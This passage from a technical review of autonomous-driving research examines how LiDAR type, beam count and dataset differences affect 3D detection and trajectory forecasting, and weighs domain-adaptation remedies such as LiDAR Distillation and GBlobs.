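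The OT128's error in this test is between 8 percent lower and 10 percent higher than the AT128's, depending on the network, but its forecasting ADE is 25 percent higher. If sparser points were the main reason for its poor forecasts, as *4DLidarOpen* suggests, they should also raise its error in this test.

The discrepancy could arise because the sensors were scored on different objects. The OT128 covers the whole area around the car, while the other two cover only the area ahead, and the paper doesn't mention limiting the forecasting score to the area that all three cover. The OT128's average may therefore include cars beside and behind, some of them crossing or overtaking, while the other averages may consist mostly of traffic ahead. The paper also doesn't compare the sensors at a common recall, so a sensor that misses difficult objects could appear to produce better forecasts.

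Planning avoids this problem because every sensor is scored on the same path, the recording car's own. The FMCW sensor still does best, with a final error 17 percent lower than the AT128's for the best of six plans and 9 percent lower for a single plan. This makes it less likely that its forecasting lead comes only from easier objects. But velocity may help planning in a different way, by revealing the recording car's speed if the correction for its motion is imperfect.

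The test set is also small, with 58 scenes covering 12 minutes and 3.5 kilometres of driving. The results come without error bars or repeated training runs. If the relative difference between two sensors had a standard deviation of 30 percent from scene to scene, which is only a guess, the average over 58 scenes would have a standard error of about 4 percent. A 7 percent lead could then easily be due to chance, but a 26 percent lead could not.

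SparseDrive's errors are also large. Its single-path error of 6.85 metres after 3 seconds equals the error from misjudging a car's speed by 2.3 metres per second throughout, which is far more than the FMCW sensor's measurement error. Turning and braking cars must cause some of the forecast error, but the network may also use the measured speeds poorly. Peri and colleagues recommend comparing forecasters with a simple constant-velocity model. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the FMCW sensor would still lead with a better forecaster.

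In the detection experiment on velocity, adding velocity increased the FMCW sensor's mAP from 21.6 to 28.8, but the same sensor and detector design scored 63.6 in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the team trained the detectors in the velocity experiment on less data or for less time. If so, velocity may have helped mainly because those detectors were weak.

Results from Shi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *4DLidarOpen*, support the same conclusion. Their CenterPoint detector already scored 87.6 for cars without velocity, and adding velocity raised the score to only 87.9. The average over five classes rose by 1.6 points, almost entirely because of pedestrians. In *4DLidarOpen*'s experiment, velocity improved the car score by 11 points and the pedestrian score by 31.

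Four of the ten *4DLidarOpen* authors work for Hesai. The company has an interest in showing that a new kind of sensor is worth buying, but it also sells the conventional AT128 and OT128, so it doesn't obviously gain from making conventional sensors look bad. The data and evaluation code are public, so others can check the comparison.

I think measured velocity likely improves forecasts, given the grid test and the radar result. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and the comparison with the OT128 probably exaggerates it.

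### Giving a forecaster LiDAR data as well as tracks

LiDAR can also affect forecasts independently of the tracks if the forecaster receives features from the point cloud. In *WOMD-LiDAR*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023) added one second of LiDAR data to more than 100,000 scenes in Waymo's forecasting dataset. They ran the scans through a detector they had already trained and gave its internal features to the forecaster Wayformer, along with the usual curated tracks and map. Wayformer predicted six paths over 8 seconds.

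| Road users | ADE without → with LiDAR | Miss rate | Forecasting mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.10 → 1.09 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.37 |
| Pedestrians | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.35 → 0.37 |
| Cyclists | 1.08 → 1.06 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

The mAP here measures forecasts, not detections. The gains from LiDAR are small, but LiDAR has little to add in this test because the curated tracks already contain accurate positions and speeds. The LiDAR features can contribute only what the boxes leave out, such as a pedestrian's posture or an object without a track.

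*MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a later Waymo study, found a larger benefit. It divided each scene into tracked road users, other objects and patches of ground, and fed features for each into Wayformer. LiDAR features reduced ADE by 6 percent, from 0.583 to 0.549 metres. Camera features reduced it to 0.548 metres, and using both did not reduce it further.

Most of the benefit came from objects outside the usual classes. ADE was 0.548 with both kinds of features, 0.565 without those objects, and 0.552 without the features of the tracked road users. More laser points on a car that already has a good track would therefore probably improve forecasts little through these features. Neither study changed the sensor, so this is an inference from what the features contributed.

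### Forecasts from 64-beam and 32-beam datasets

An older comparison seems to show that beam count has a large effect. LaserFlow is a joint model that detects vehicles and forecasts their motion from the grid of laser measurements. In *LaserFlow*, Meyer, Charland and colleagues (2020) tested the model on ATG4D, an Uber dataset with a 64-beam LiDAR, and on nuScenes, which has a 32-beam LiDAR. They also listed published results for another joint model, SpAGNN. Errors are in centimetres.

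| Model and dataset | Beams | Error now | 1 second ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaserFlow, ATG4D | 64 | 19 | 31 | 99 |
| LaserFlow, nuScenes | 32 | 25 | 52 | 143 |
| SpAGNN, ATG4D | 64 | 22 | 33 | 96 |
| SpAGNN, nuScenes | 32 | 22 | 58 | 145 |

LaserFlow's forecast error at 3 seconds is 44 percent higher on nuScenes than on the other dataset, and its detection AP is 56.1 on nuScenes compared with 84.5. SpAGNN locates vehicles equally well on both datasets at the start of the forecast, but its error at 3 seconds is 51 percent higher on nuScenes, so it must estimate or predict their motion less accurately there.

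Fewer beams could cause the higher errors on nuScenes, but so could other differences, such as its smaller training set (270,000 sweeps, compared with 1.2 million for ATG4D). Meyer and colleagues also scored forecasts within areas of different shapes, and at 60 percent recall on nuScenes but 80 percent on ATG4D. The lower recall should make nuScenes look easier, so it can't explain the higher errors.

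LaserFlow also received five sweeps on both datasets. The nuScenes sensor turns 20 times a second, so these sweeps span 0.2 seconds. If the ATG4D sensor turns ten times a second, as many lidars do, its five sweeps cover twice as much of each car's motion. This would make speeds easier to estimate, regardless of the number of beams.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have varied beam count alone and measured the error of the resulting forecasts. Ding and colleagues come close, comparing sensors with three different beam counts at one intersection, but they evaluated tracking and did not go on to forecasting. More beams typically lengthened the tracks of large vehicles by about 20 metres and had little effect on those of small road users.

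A good experiment would mount LiDARs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 beams on one moving car, at nearly the same height and with the same field of view, rotation rate and horizontal resolution. Annotators would label the merged scans once, so that all sensors share the same objects and true paths. The researchers would then train a detector for each sensor, run it with a tracker on scenes it hadn't trained on, and train a forecaster on the resulting tracks. Comparing this forecaster with a second one, trained only on curated tracks and used with every sensor, would show how much of the loss in forecast accuracy comes from track errors the second forecaster hadn't seen in training.

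All sensors would need to be scored on the same list of road users, with missed ones counted as failures. Displacement errors could cover only the road users that every sensor detected. Separating the results by distance and by how long each object had been in view would also help, because position errors do more harm when the history is short. If differences between scenes are as large as assumed earlier, reducing the standard error to 1 percent would take about 900 scenes. Each forecaster should also be trained several times.

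Researchers could compare the value of beams and velocity by thinning the scans from an FMCW sensor to half and a quarter of their lines, then training forecasters with and without velocity at each density. If the full scans had 128 lines, this would show whether 32 lines with velocity lead to better forecasts than 128 lines without it.

Researchers could start much of this work with existing data from *4DLidarOpen*. They could retrain SparseDrive without the velocity channel, thin the AT128's scans, and score all three sensors only on objects in the area they share. Thinned scans are a poor guide to how a real sparse sensor performs, but they would at least show whether, and how quickly, forecasts get worse as scan lines are removed.

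## Forecasters tested on a dataset they were not trained on

Forecasters become less accurate on unfamiliar datasets even when they receive curated tracks and never process LiDAR data. Detector errors cannot cause this loss, so it must come from other differences between the datasets. Researchers measure the loss as they do for detectors, by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another.

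### How forecasting datasets differ

The most common datasets are nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion (Waymo's forecasting dataset). *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) list most of the differences in the table below. The nuScenes sampling rate comes from *SHARP* (2026).

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion |
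|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| History | 2 s | 5 s | 1.1 s |
| Future to predict | 6 s | 6 s | 8 s |
| Spacing of map points | about 1 m | 0.2–2 m | about 0.5 m |
| Road users to predict per scene | 1 | 1 | up to 8 |
| Cities | Boston and Singapore | six in the US | six in the US |

Two seconds of history contain five positions in nuScenes, counting the current one, but 21 at ten positions per second. If each position has an independent error of σ, the straight-line forecaster described earlier has an error of 2.57σ three seconds ahead with five positions and 1.46σ with 21. Interpolating between the nuScenes positions puts the data in the same format as the other datasets, but doesn't add the information that more measurements would provide.

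The tracks also come from different kinds of recording. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 datasets, of which seven come from instrumented vehicles, seven from fixed cameras and ten from drones. A drone records road users that other traffic would hide from a car's sensors. *CAMNet* (2025) used tracks built from the status messages that vehicles broadcast by radio. These tracks have gaps and cover few vehicles at once. Forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 did worse on them than a constant-velocity assumption.

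A fair comparison requires a common format. Feng and colleagues cut every scene to 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds of future, dropped height and box size, and centred the coordinates on the vehicle to be predicted. They spaced all map points half a metre apart, kept the map within 100 metres, and tested forecasts only for vehicles. Yao and colleagues used 5 seconds of history and 4.1 seconds of future. They also removed lane boundaries from both datasets because Waymo doesn't provide them inside junctions.

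Such a conversion can change how hard the task is. With 5 seconds of history, the forecast in a Waymo scene starts 3.9 seconds later than Waymo intended. Waymo picked scenes that contain a difficult moment, such as one car braking for another, and after the conversion that moment may already be part of the history.

### Three forecasters on three datasets

Feng and colleagues trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, a much smaller forecaster, on each dataset and tested them on all three. Their main score is the brier-minFDE, which takes the final error of the best of six paths and adds a penalty if the model gave that path a low probability p:

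brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

The penalty is at most 1, and it is 0.69 if the model assigns all six paths the same probability. Each cell gives the scores of MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, in that order. Lower scores are better.

| Trained on | Training samples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 / 3.06 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.68 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 7.16 / 6.89 |
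| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 / 3.69 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.38 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.80 / 4.43 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 / 3.12 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.60 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.10 / 2.47 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 / 2.32 / 3.07 | 1.99 / 2.12 / 2.54 | 2.13 / 2.09 / 2.47 |

MTR's error on Waymo is 120 percent higher after training on Argoverse 2 than after training on Waymo, and 246 percent higher after training on nuScenes. Its error on nuScenes is only 8 percent higher after training on Waymo than after training on nuScenes. For all three models, Waymo is the best training set for forecasting on a different dataset, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes.

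This order partly reflects the amount of data. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset, the order stayed the same, but Waymo's lead shrank. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained model's lead over the nuScenes-trained model fell from 1.25 to 0.44. On nuScenes, its lead over the Argoverse 2-trained model fell from 0.62 to 0.25. More than half of Waymo's advantage therefore seems to come from the dataset's size.

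Feng and colleagues attribute the rest to variety. The share of turns in Waymo is about twice that in the other two datasets. They also measured how far each vehicle's true final position was from the one predicted by a Kalman filter, a simple forecasting method. The error is below 10 metres for about 24 percent of vehicles in Waymo, compared with 42 percent in nuScenes and 46 percent in Argoverse 2. Vehicles with small errors are easy to forecast, and a model trained mostly on them has few chances to learn harder cases.

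Pooling the three training sets helped most on nuScenes, where MTR's error fell by 21 percent and the model took first place on the public leaderboard. It made almost no difference on Waymo, which is unsurprising since Waymo supplies 89 percent of the pool. The improvement on nuScenes came largely from turning vehicles. The error fell from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for vehicles driving straight, and it rose slightly for stationary ones. In the most difficult group by the Kalman measure, it fell only from 4.25 to 4.20.

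AutoBot benefited least from the extra data, probably because it has only 1.5 million parameters, compared with MTR's 60 million. It was also the least accurate of the three models on Argoverse 2 and Waymo when trained on them, but it had the lowest error in all four transfers to those datasets. A larger model may learn more patterns that hold only in the dataset it was trained on.

### Moving to another city

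Differences in format and labelling can remain after conversion, so Feng and colleagues also tested transfer within nuPlan, a planning dataset recorded in four cities. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities. The table shows the brier-minFDE scores.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
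| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

A change of city can double the error, even when the data format and labelling process stay the same. The Boston model's error in Pittsburgh is 71 percent higher than the Pittsburgh model's, while the Pittsburgh model does almost as well in Boston as the Boston model. Feng and colleagues expected Singapore to be the worst training city because traffic there drives on the left, but that can't explain the gap between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic drives on the right. With so few samples, some of these differences may also come from which scenes were in the training set.

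Some of the loss may come from leaving familiar streets rather than from different driving. NAVSIM is a benchmark, made from nuPlan recordings, for models that plan the car's path directly from sensor data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 percent of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They retrained the models on a split with separate areas for training and testing, then compared both versions on scenes that neither was trained on. The versions trained on separate areas scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. A planner without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

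For one of these models, DiffusionDrive, the difference was 6.9 points where the original training drives had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere. Poh and colleagues also cite map-building studies that report overlaps of about 85 percent for the standard nuScenes split and 54 percent for Argoverse 2. A forecaster receives the map as input, so it gains less from memorizing it. Still, if it memorizes how traffic moves at particular junctions, its score on its own dataset is inflated, which makes the loss from transfer look larger.

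### Waymo and Argoverse 2 in both directions

Yao and colleagues compared three forecasters with different built-in assumptions. QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) represent a path as a sequence of points. The team's own model, EP (345,000), represents past and future paths as polynomials, which are smooth curves described by a few coefficients. Using polynomials prevents EP from reproducing every jitter in a track, but also limits the motion it can describe.

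They trained EP in several ways. EP-F learns mainly from the one road user that the benchmark scores. It predicts a single path for each of the others, and these predictions count less in training. EP-Q treats all road users equally and predicts several paths for each, as QCNet does. The table gives the final error, in metres, of the best of six predicted paths after 4.1 seconds. The last column adds the published increase in error to the score on Waymo.

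| Forecaster | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.37 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raises the error on Argoverse 2 by 73 percent for QCNet and Forecast-MAE, 54 percent for EP-F and 30 percent for EP-Q. EP-Q's increase is smaller partly because its error is already high when it is trained on Argoverse 2. When both models are trained on Waymo, its error is only 1 percent lower than QCNet's, though averaged over the whole path it is 12 percent lower, at 0.61 metres against 0.70. Memory limits also restricted QCNet to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements, which may have reduced its accuracy. EP-Q, a polynomial model, therefore transfers at least as well as QCNet,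 which is 22 times its size, but the evidence that it transfers better is modest.

Training on all road users, rather than only the scored one, reduced the average error on Argoverse 2 from 0.68 to 0.61 metres for EP and from 0.74 to 0.70 metres for QCNet. Yao and colleagues describe QCNet as less robust with this method because its error on Argoverse 2 went from 88 to 102 percent above its error on Waymo. That percentage rose only because QCNet's error fell by more on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. A developer who wants accurate forecasts on Argoverse 2 would still choose the version trained on all road users.

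Models trained on Argoverse 2 transferred better than those trained on Waymo. The researchers had expected the reverse because Waymo has more than twice as many training scenes. When EP-Q was trained on Argoverse 2, the average error for its most likely path was 0.02 metres lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. When it was trained on Waymo, the error was 0.64 metres higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo.

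This seems to contradict *UniTraj*'s ranking, but the result depends on the comparison. Yao and colleagues compared each model's error on the new dataset with its error on its own, and Waymo is the easier dataset in this format. The domain gap used for detectors compares it instead with a model trained on the target:

| EP-Q, most likely path | Error on the target | Error after training on the target | Increase |
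|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 → Waymo | 1.14 m | 0.82 m | 39% |
| Waymo → Argoverse 2 | 1.46 m | 1.16 m | 26% |

By this measure, Waymo is the better training set, as in *UniTraj*. This also holds for Forecast-MAE, whose error rose by nearly the same number of metres in both directions. The two studies therefore rank the datasets in the same order for at least these two models, but a proper ranking would require testing models trained on each dataset on the same third dataset.

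The size of the loss still differs. *UniTraj*'s MTR had an error 120 percent higher on Waymo after training on Argoverse 2, compared with 39 percent for EP-Q. The longer history and shorter forecast in the 2025 study probably explain much of this, along with the different scores and models. Yao and colleagues suggest that with a 5-second history, the model no longer had to predict many of Waymo's difficult moments. They also found in earlier work that Waymo's tracks contain less noise, which would make them easy to predict for a model trained on the noisier Argoverse 2. They tested neither explanation with a controlled amount of noise.

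### Predicting which datasets transfer

Westny and colleagues trained QCNet on each of their 24 datasets and tested it on all the others, which gave 552 transfers. They converted the tracks to ten positions per second and scored the best of six predicted paths over 3 seconds.

To find out what makes a transfer work, they trained a separate network to summarise each scene as 32 numbers and described every dataset by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its scenes. They then measured how poorly the training dataset S covers the target T with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

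D(T‖S) = ½ [tr(Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T) + (μ_S − μ_T)ᵀΣ_S⁻¹(μ_S − μ_T) − 32 + ln(det Σ_S / det Σ_T)]

Because the divergence uses the inverse of Σ_S, it is large when the target varies in ways that the training data hardly does. A varied dataset can therefore cover a uniform one without the reverse being true. The divergence is 358 when Waymo is the training set and nuScenes is the target, and 36,602 when they are swapped. This matches the large asymmetry between the two datasets in *UniTraj*.

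Across all transfers, the divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the forecast error, compared with 0.62 for the ratio of average speeds alone. Differences in dataset size, the number and types of road users, and length of history added little to a model that already included the divergence.

The correlation is probably lower among similar datasets. The 24 datasets include motorways and pedestrian squares, and a model trained on pedestrians can be expected to do badly on a motorway. Westny and colleagues also used the raw error, which is high on some target datasets regardless of the training data. A developer choosing between Waymo and Argoverse 2 would learn more from a test that used only urban driving datasets and compared each model's error with that of a model trained on the target dataset.

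### Physical constraints and drone recordings

More recent work has tried to reduce these losses. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, built two constraints into a forecaster. The first is a simple model of how vehicles steer. With position (x, y), heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ, acceleration a and wheelbase L,

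dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v tan δ) / L,  dv/dt = a

The network estimates the last two rates, and the equations turn them into a path, which later layers adjust to the map and traffic. A path built this way can't slide sideways. The second constraint, on the map, is applied during training. The model replaces half of its internal map features with random numbers and must still make nearly the same prediction, so that it relies on the other half. The researchers hope that this other half holds what cities have in common.

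They trained on nuPlan and tested on nuScenes, using only nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes because both datasets include Boston and Singapore. They also trained on a tenth of Waymo and tested on nuPlan. The table compares their model with Wayformer, which had the lowest average error of eight existing forecasters. Results are averaged over three training runs.

| Transfer | Model | ADE | FDE | Miss rate |
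|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan → nuScenes | Wayformer | 1.04 | 2.62 | 46.9% |
| nuPlan → nuScenes | Physics-guided | 0.90 | 2.21 | 39.8% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | Wayformer | 0.75 | 2.03 | 31.7% |
| Waymo → nuPlan | Physics-guided | 0.72 | 1.95 | 31.5% |

The model clearly helps in the first transfer, but its lead in the second is only 3 to 4 percent. This may be because Waymo's scenes are varied enough for an ordinary forecaster to learn general patterns. The second lead could also be due to chance, since the full model's ADE on nuScenes was 0.90 in the main experiment and 0.85 in a later one, a difference larger than the 0.025-metre lead. In the later experiment, ADE rose to 1.01 without the steering equations, 1.03 without the map constraint and 1.48 without either.

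Zong and colleagues did not train any model on the target datasets, so the domain gap is unknown. Their results are roughly comparable with those in *UniTraj*, which used the same history and horizon. Their model's brier-minFDE on nuScenes is 2.86, the same as MTR's in *UniTraj* after training on nuScenes. The remaining domain gap on nuScenes could therefore be small, although the two studies may have scored different scenes.

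In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) used drones about 100 metres above busy junctions to record dense traffic, mostly in Germany. They trained the forecaster ScePT on 505 scenes from one junction in Munich and tested it on nuScenes. Its final error for vehicles after 4 seconds was 3.05 metres, almost the same as the 3.00 metres after training on nuScenes. Training on both reduced the error to 1.67 metres. Adding three more locations did not reduce it further.

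The model trained on nuScenes was probably weak. Roughly doubling its training scenes with foreign data cut its error by 44 percent, and one German junction is unlikely to teach a model as much about Boston and Singapore as recordings from those cities would. Selzer and Flohr also observe that the combined model predicts more cautious movement, which would suit a dataset with many slow or stationary cars. Training on more locations doesn't always help. On a junction in San Francisco, a model trained only on Munich had an error of 0.80 metres, while one trained on all three German locations had an error of 0.98 metres.

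*Shift & Drift* (2026) tested nuPlan-trained planners in scenes that drones recorded in four German cities and San Francisco. Planners that learned by imitating human drivers failed often, especially among many pedestrians. Planning the car's own path is a different task from forecasting, but forecasters trained on nuPlan may also struggle on crowded streets.

### End-to-end driving models

End-to-end models plan the car's path directly from sensor data, often only camera images. Recent tests between datasets or cities score this path rather than forecasts for other road users. SparseDrive, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, according to *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). Models trained on NAVSIM and tested on nuScenes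 had errors of 0.48 metres in *ForeDrive* (2026), 0.89 in *SV-WAM* (2026) and 1.28 in *GeoWAM* (2026). GeoWAM's error fell to 0.89 when it first learned from additional driving images. Low path errors don't require much understanding of traffic. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* found that continuing at the current velocity gave an ADE of 1.39 metres over 3 seconds in the German cities of KITScenes. Three models that received the car's current speed and acceleration as direct input to their planners did better, with ADEs of 0.87 to 0.95 metres, but all the others did worse, with 1.83 to 3.80. A car measures its own motion directly but has to infer other road users' motion from detections, so a small error in its own path isn't evidence of good forecasts for them. KITScenes can't yet be used to test those forecasts because it has no labels for other road users.

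### How much these losses depend on the sensor

These forecasters receive curated tracks, so the LiDAR has little remaining influence on their input. The losses in these studies therefore come mostly from differences in traffic, streets, maps, scene selection and format. The tests within nuPlan show that a change of city alone can cause a large loss.

nuScenes, which has a 32-beam sensor, was a poor training set for detectors. It is also the worst of the three datasets in *UniTraj* for training forecasters, which never receive its laser points. Its small size and limited variety are enough to explain the forecasting result, and they could also explain part of the detection result, so the sparse sensor may not be the only cause.

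The KITScenes test is one of the few to compare models with and without LiDAR after a change of dataset. TransFuser, which combines cameras and LiDAR, had an ADE of 0.95 metres, and its camera-only version had 0.94. LiDAR brought no benefit, but both models received the car's speed as input, which matters most for this score. The test does not show whether LiDAR from an unfamiliar sensor would help or harm forecasts for other road users.

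The performance a complete system loses on a new dataset can't be calculated by adding the detector's loss to the forecaster's, because the forecaster would receive the detector's errors on unfamiliar streets, where it may be less able to use the map to correct them. Researchers could measure this effect by testing the same forecaster on its own dataset and on a new one, using both curated and perceived tracks on each. If perceived tracks increased the error more on the new dataset, the cause could be worse tracks or a forecaster that handles track errors less well there. Running the forecaster on tracks from a detector trained on the new dataset would help to separate these causes.

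## Trials of remedies and what they reveal about causes

If a remedy corrects one difference between two datasets and much of the lost accuracy returns, that difference probably caused much of the loss. The usual measure is the share of the gap that the remedy closes:

gap closed = (AP with remedy − AP untreated) / (AP trained on target − AP untreated)

A remedy may work for a different reason from the one its inventors give, so its success does not always reveal the cause of the problem. A remedy can also close more than 100 percent of the performance gap, because the target-trained detector used as the reference can itself be weak when the target dataset is small.

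### Thinning dense scans for a sparse target

Wei and colleagues tested point density as a cause with LiDAR Distillation in 2022. They trained one detector, the teacher, on Waymo's full scans. A copy, the student, started from the teacher's weights and trained on the same scans with half the beams removed. The student learned from the labelled boxes as usual, but it also had to reproduce the teacher's internal features wherever an object seemed likely. With M such regions, teacher features b and student features b′, the training loss was

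L = L_boxes + (λ/M) × Σ ‖bⱼ − b′ⱼ‖

The student then became the teacher for the next halving of the beams, until 16 remained, which is Waymo's equivalent of the 32 in nuScenes. The last step also thinned the points along each line. The method requires the target sensor's layout and typical number of points per line, but no training scans or labels from the target.

Wei and colleagues compared the method with size correction, which rescales the source cars to the target's average size, and with self-training, which uses unlabelled target scans. The self-training method comes from *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021). It first trains a detector on randomly stretched or shrunk source cars. The detector then draws boxes on the target scans and predicts how well each one fits. Boxes with a high predicted fit become labels, doubtful ones mark areas to ignore, and the rest are discarded. The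 method keeps the better of the old and new versions of each box, trains the detector on the result, and repeats.

The table gives AP for cars at an IoU of 0.7 for versions of SECOND trained on Waymo. The KITTI scores and the score for training on nuScenes come from Lu and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from these scores. The self-training scores come from two detectors, each adapted to the dataset in its column.

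| Remedy | Needed from the target | nuScenes | Gap closed | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.2 | – | 27.5 |
| Random object scaling | nothing | 17.3 | 0% | 51.4 |
| Size correction | average car size | 18.6 | 8% | – |
| Self-training | unlabelled scans | 20.2 | 17% | 61.8 |
| Random changes of density | nothing | 21.8 | 26% | 43.3 |
| Sparsity-invariant training | nothing | 22.3 | 29% | 53.6 |
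| LiDAR Distillation | sensor layout | 22.9 | 32% | – |
| Distillation and self-training | layout, unlabelled scans | 24.5 | 41% | – |
| Training on nuScenes | labelled scans | 34.9 | 100% | – |

Wei and colleagues conclude that LiDAR density is the key factor among the many differences between Waymo and nuScenes. Correcting for density helps more than correcting for car size, but about two thirds of the gap remains. The score on nuScenes rose as the training scans came closer to its density, from 17.2 with 64 beams to 20.7 with 32, 21.5 with 16, and 22.9 with 16 beams and half the points per beam. The score on Waymo fell from 54.0 to 40.0.

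Wei and colleagues thinned KITTI's test scans and ran PointPillars on them to separate the effect of density from that of the teacher. These are its scores for cars at the moderate difficulty level.

| Test scans | Untreated | Self-training | Trained on thinned scans | Thinned scans and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 57.6 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points | 57.8 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
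| 16 beams | 47.5 | 42.4 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points | 38.8 | 37.0 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

Thinning the training data accounted for three quarters of the improvement on the sparsest scans but only a quarter with 32 beams, where the rest came from the teacher. Copying features from dense scans explains only part of the teacher's contribution. Starting the student from the teacher's weights, without any feature matching, raised the 32-beam score from 67.0 to 68.7, about half of what the teacher added. A student that starts this way has in effect trained for twice as long, which may itself improve the score.

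Self-training made the detector worse at all four densities. A detector that performs poorly on sparse scans also labels them badly, and training on those labels reinforces its mistakes.

### Gains that need another explanation

Differences in car size matter much more between Waymo and KITTI. In the 2020 experiments that identified the problem, size correction closed 61 percent of PointRCNN's gap. Self-training raises SECOND's score from 27.5 to 61.8, but random object scaling alone raises it to 51.4. About 70 percent of the gain therefore requires no target scans and comes from making the detector less dependent on cars being a particular size. Yang and colleagues found that self-training combined with size correction beat a detector trained on KITTI, which has only 3,712 training frames.

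Sparsity-invariant training (Lu et al., 2025) also does well on KITTI, but its success is harder to explain. The method makes several thinned copies of each Waymo scan and usually picks the one on which the current detector is least confident. As in LiDAR Distillation, a teacher receives the full scan and a student receives the thinned one. The student is trained to match the teacher's features for each object and the similarities between different objects' features.

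Random thinning without a teacher raised the KITTI score from 27.5 to 43.9, although KITTI and Waymo both have 64 beams. KITTI is somewhat sparser, with about 4.0 lines on a car 50 metres away against Waymo's 5.4. But the same thinning raised the nuScenes score by only 2.9 points, even though nuScenes has just 1.3 lines on that car. If thinning worked only by matching densities, the gain should have been larger on nuScenes. Thinning may also stop the detector from relying on fine detail found only in Waymo, which would help on any new dataset.

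This weakens the estimate that density explains a third of the gap between Waymo and nuScenes, since some of that third could be the same general benefit. The estimate could also be too low, because thinned Waymo scans still lack the beam angles of the real nuScenes sensor, and a more accurate imitation might close more of the gap. Density is probably a substantial cause, but these trials can't show how much of the gap it explains.

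The trials also cover only cars (all vehicles, in Waymo's case). Pedestrians receive fewer LiDAR points than cars and vary less in size between countries, so the remedies could rank differently for them.

Adapting a detector to one target dataset can worsen its performance on others, which is a problem for a developer who wants one detector for several vehicles. After self-training on KITTI, SECOND's score fell from 55.7 to 34.1 on Waymo and from 17.2 to 10.2 on nuScenes. Sparsity-invariant training kept the Waymo score at 51.3.

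*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* changes what the network predicts instead of its input. The network receives one scan but learns to predict a simple model of the scene built from many scans, in which any single scan's line pattern should matter less. This helps on unseen sensors in some setups, so the pattern in the training labels may also be part of the problem. The evidence comes from labelling points and may not carry over to detecting objects with boxes.

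### Local shape instead of absolute position

Most detectors receive each point's coordinates relative to the sensor. Malić and colleagues argue that this lets a detector learn where objects usually are instead of what they look like. Their GBlobs method replaces the coordinates with a description of the points in each voxel. For N points pᵢ with mean μ, it calculates the covariance

C = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

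which describes how far the points spread in each direction, and so whether they form a line, a surface or a cloud. The detector receives these nine numbers and the mean position in a local frame. It can still work out where an object is from the location of the voxel in the grid. GBlobs needs no target data, and the detector otherwise trains as usual.

The table shows AP for Voxel R-CNN without and with GBlobs.

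| Trained on → tested on | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 19.3 → 78.8 | 64.0 → 66.0 | 57.1 → 58.7 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 28.8 → 54.0 | 18.7 → 33.2 | 15.8 → 25.7 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 19.1 → 20.1 | 8.4 → 9.1 | 0.6 → 5.1 |

When a detector is trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, GBlobs raises the score for cars by 59 points and for the other classes by about 2 each. A SECOND detector trained on KITTI scores 80.9 for cars, so GBlobs nearly closes the gap, although the detectors and difficulty levels differ. This is surprising because the loss came largely from the size of German cars, and GBlobs has no information about their size. One explanation is that a detector with absolute coordinates learns to put a typical Waymo box at a typical height, while a detector without them has to measure the car from its points. If so, the difference in car size causes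 such a large loss only because the detector relies on absolute position instead of measuring the car.

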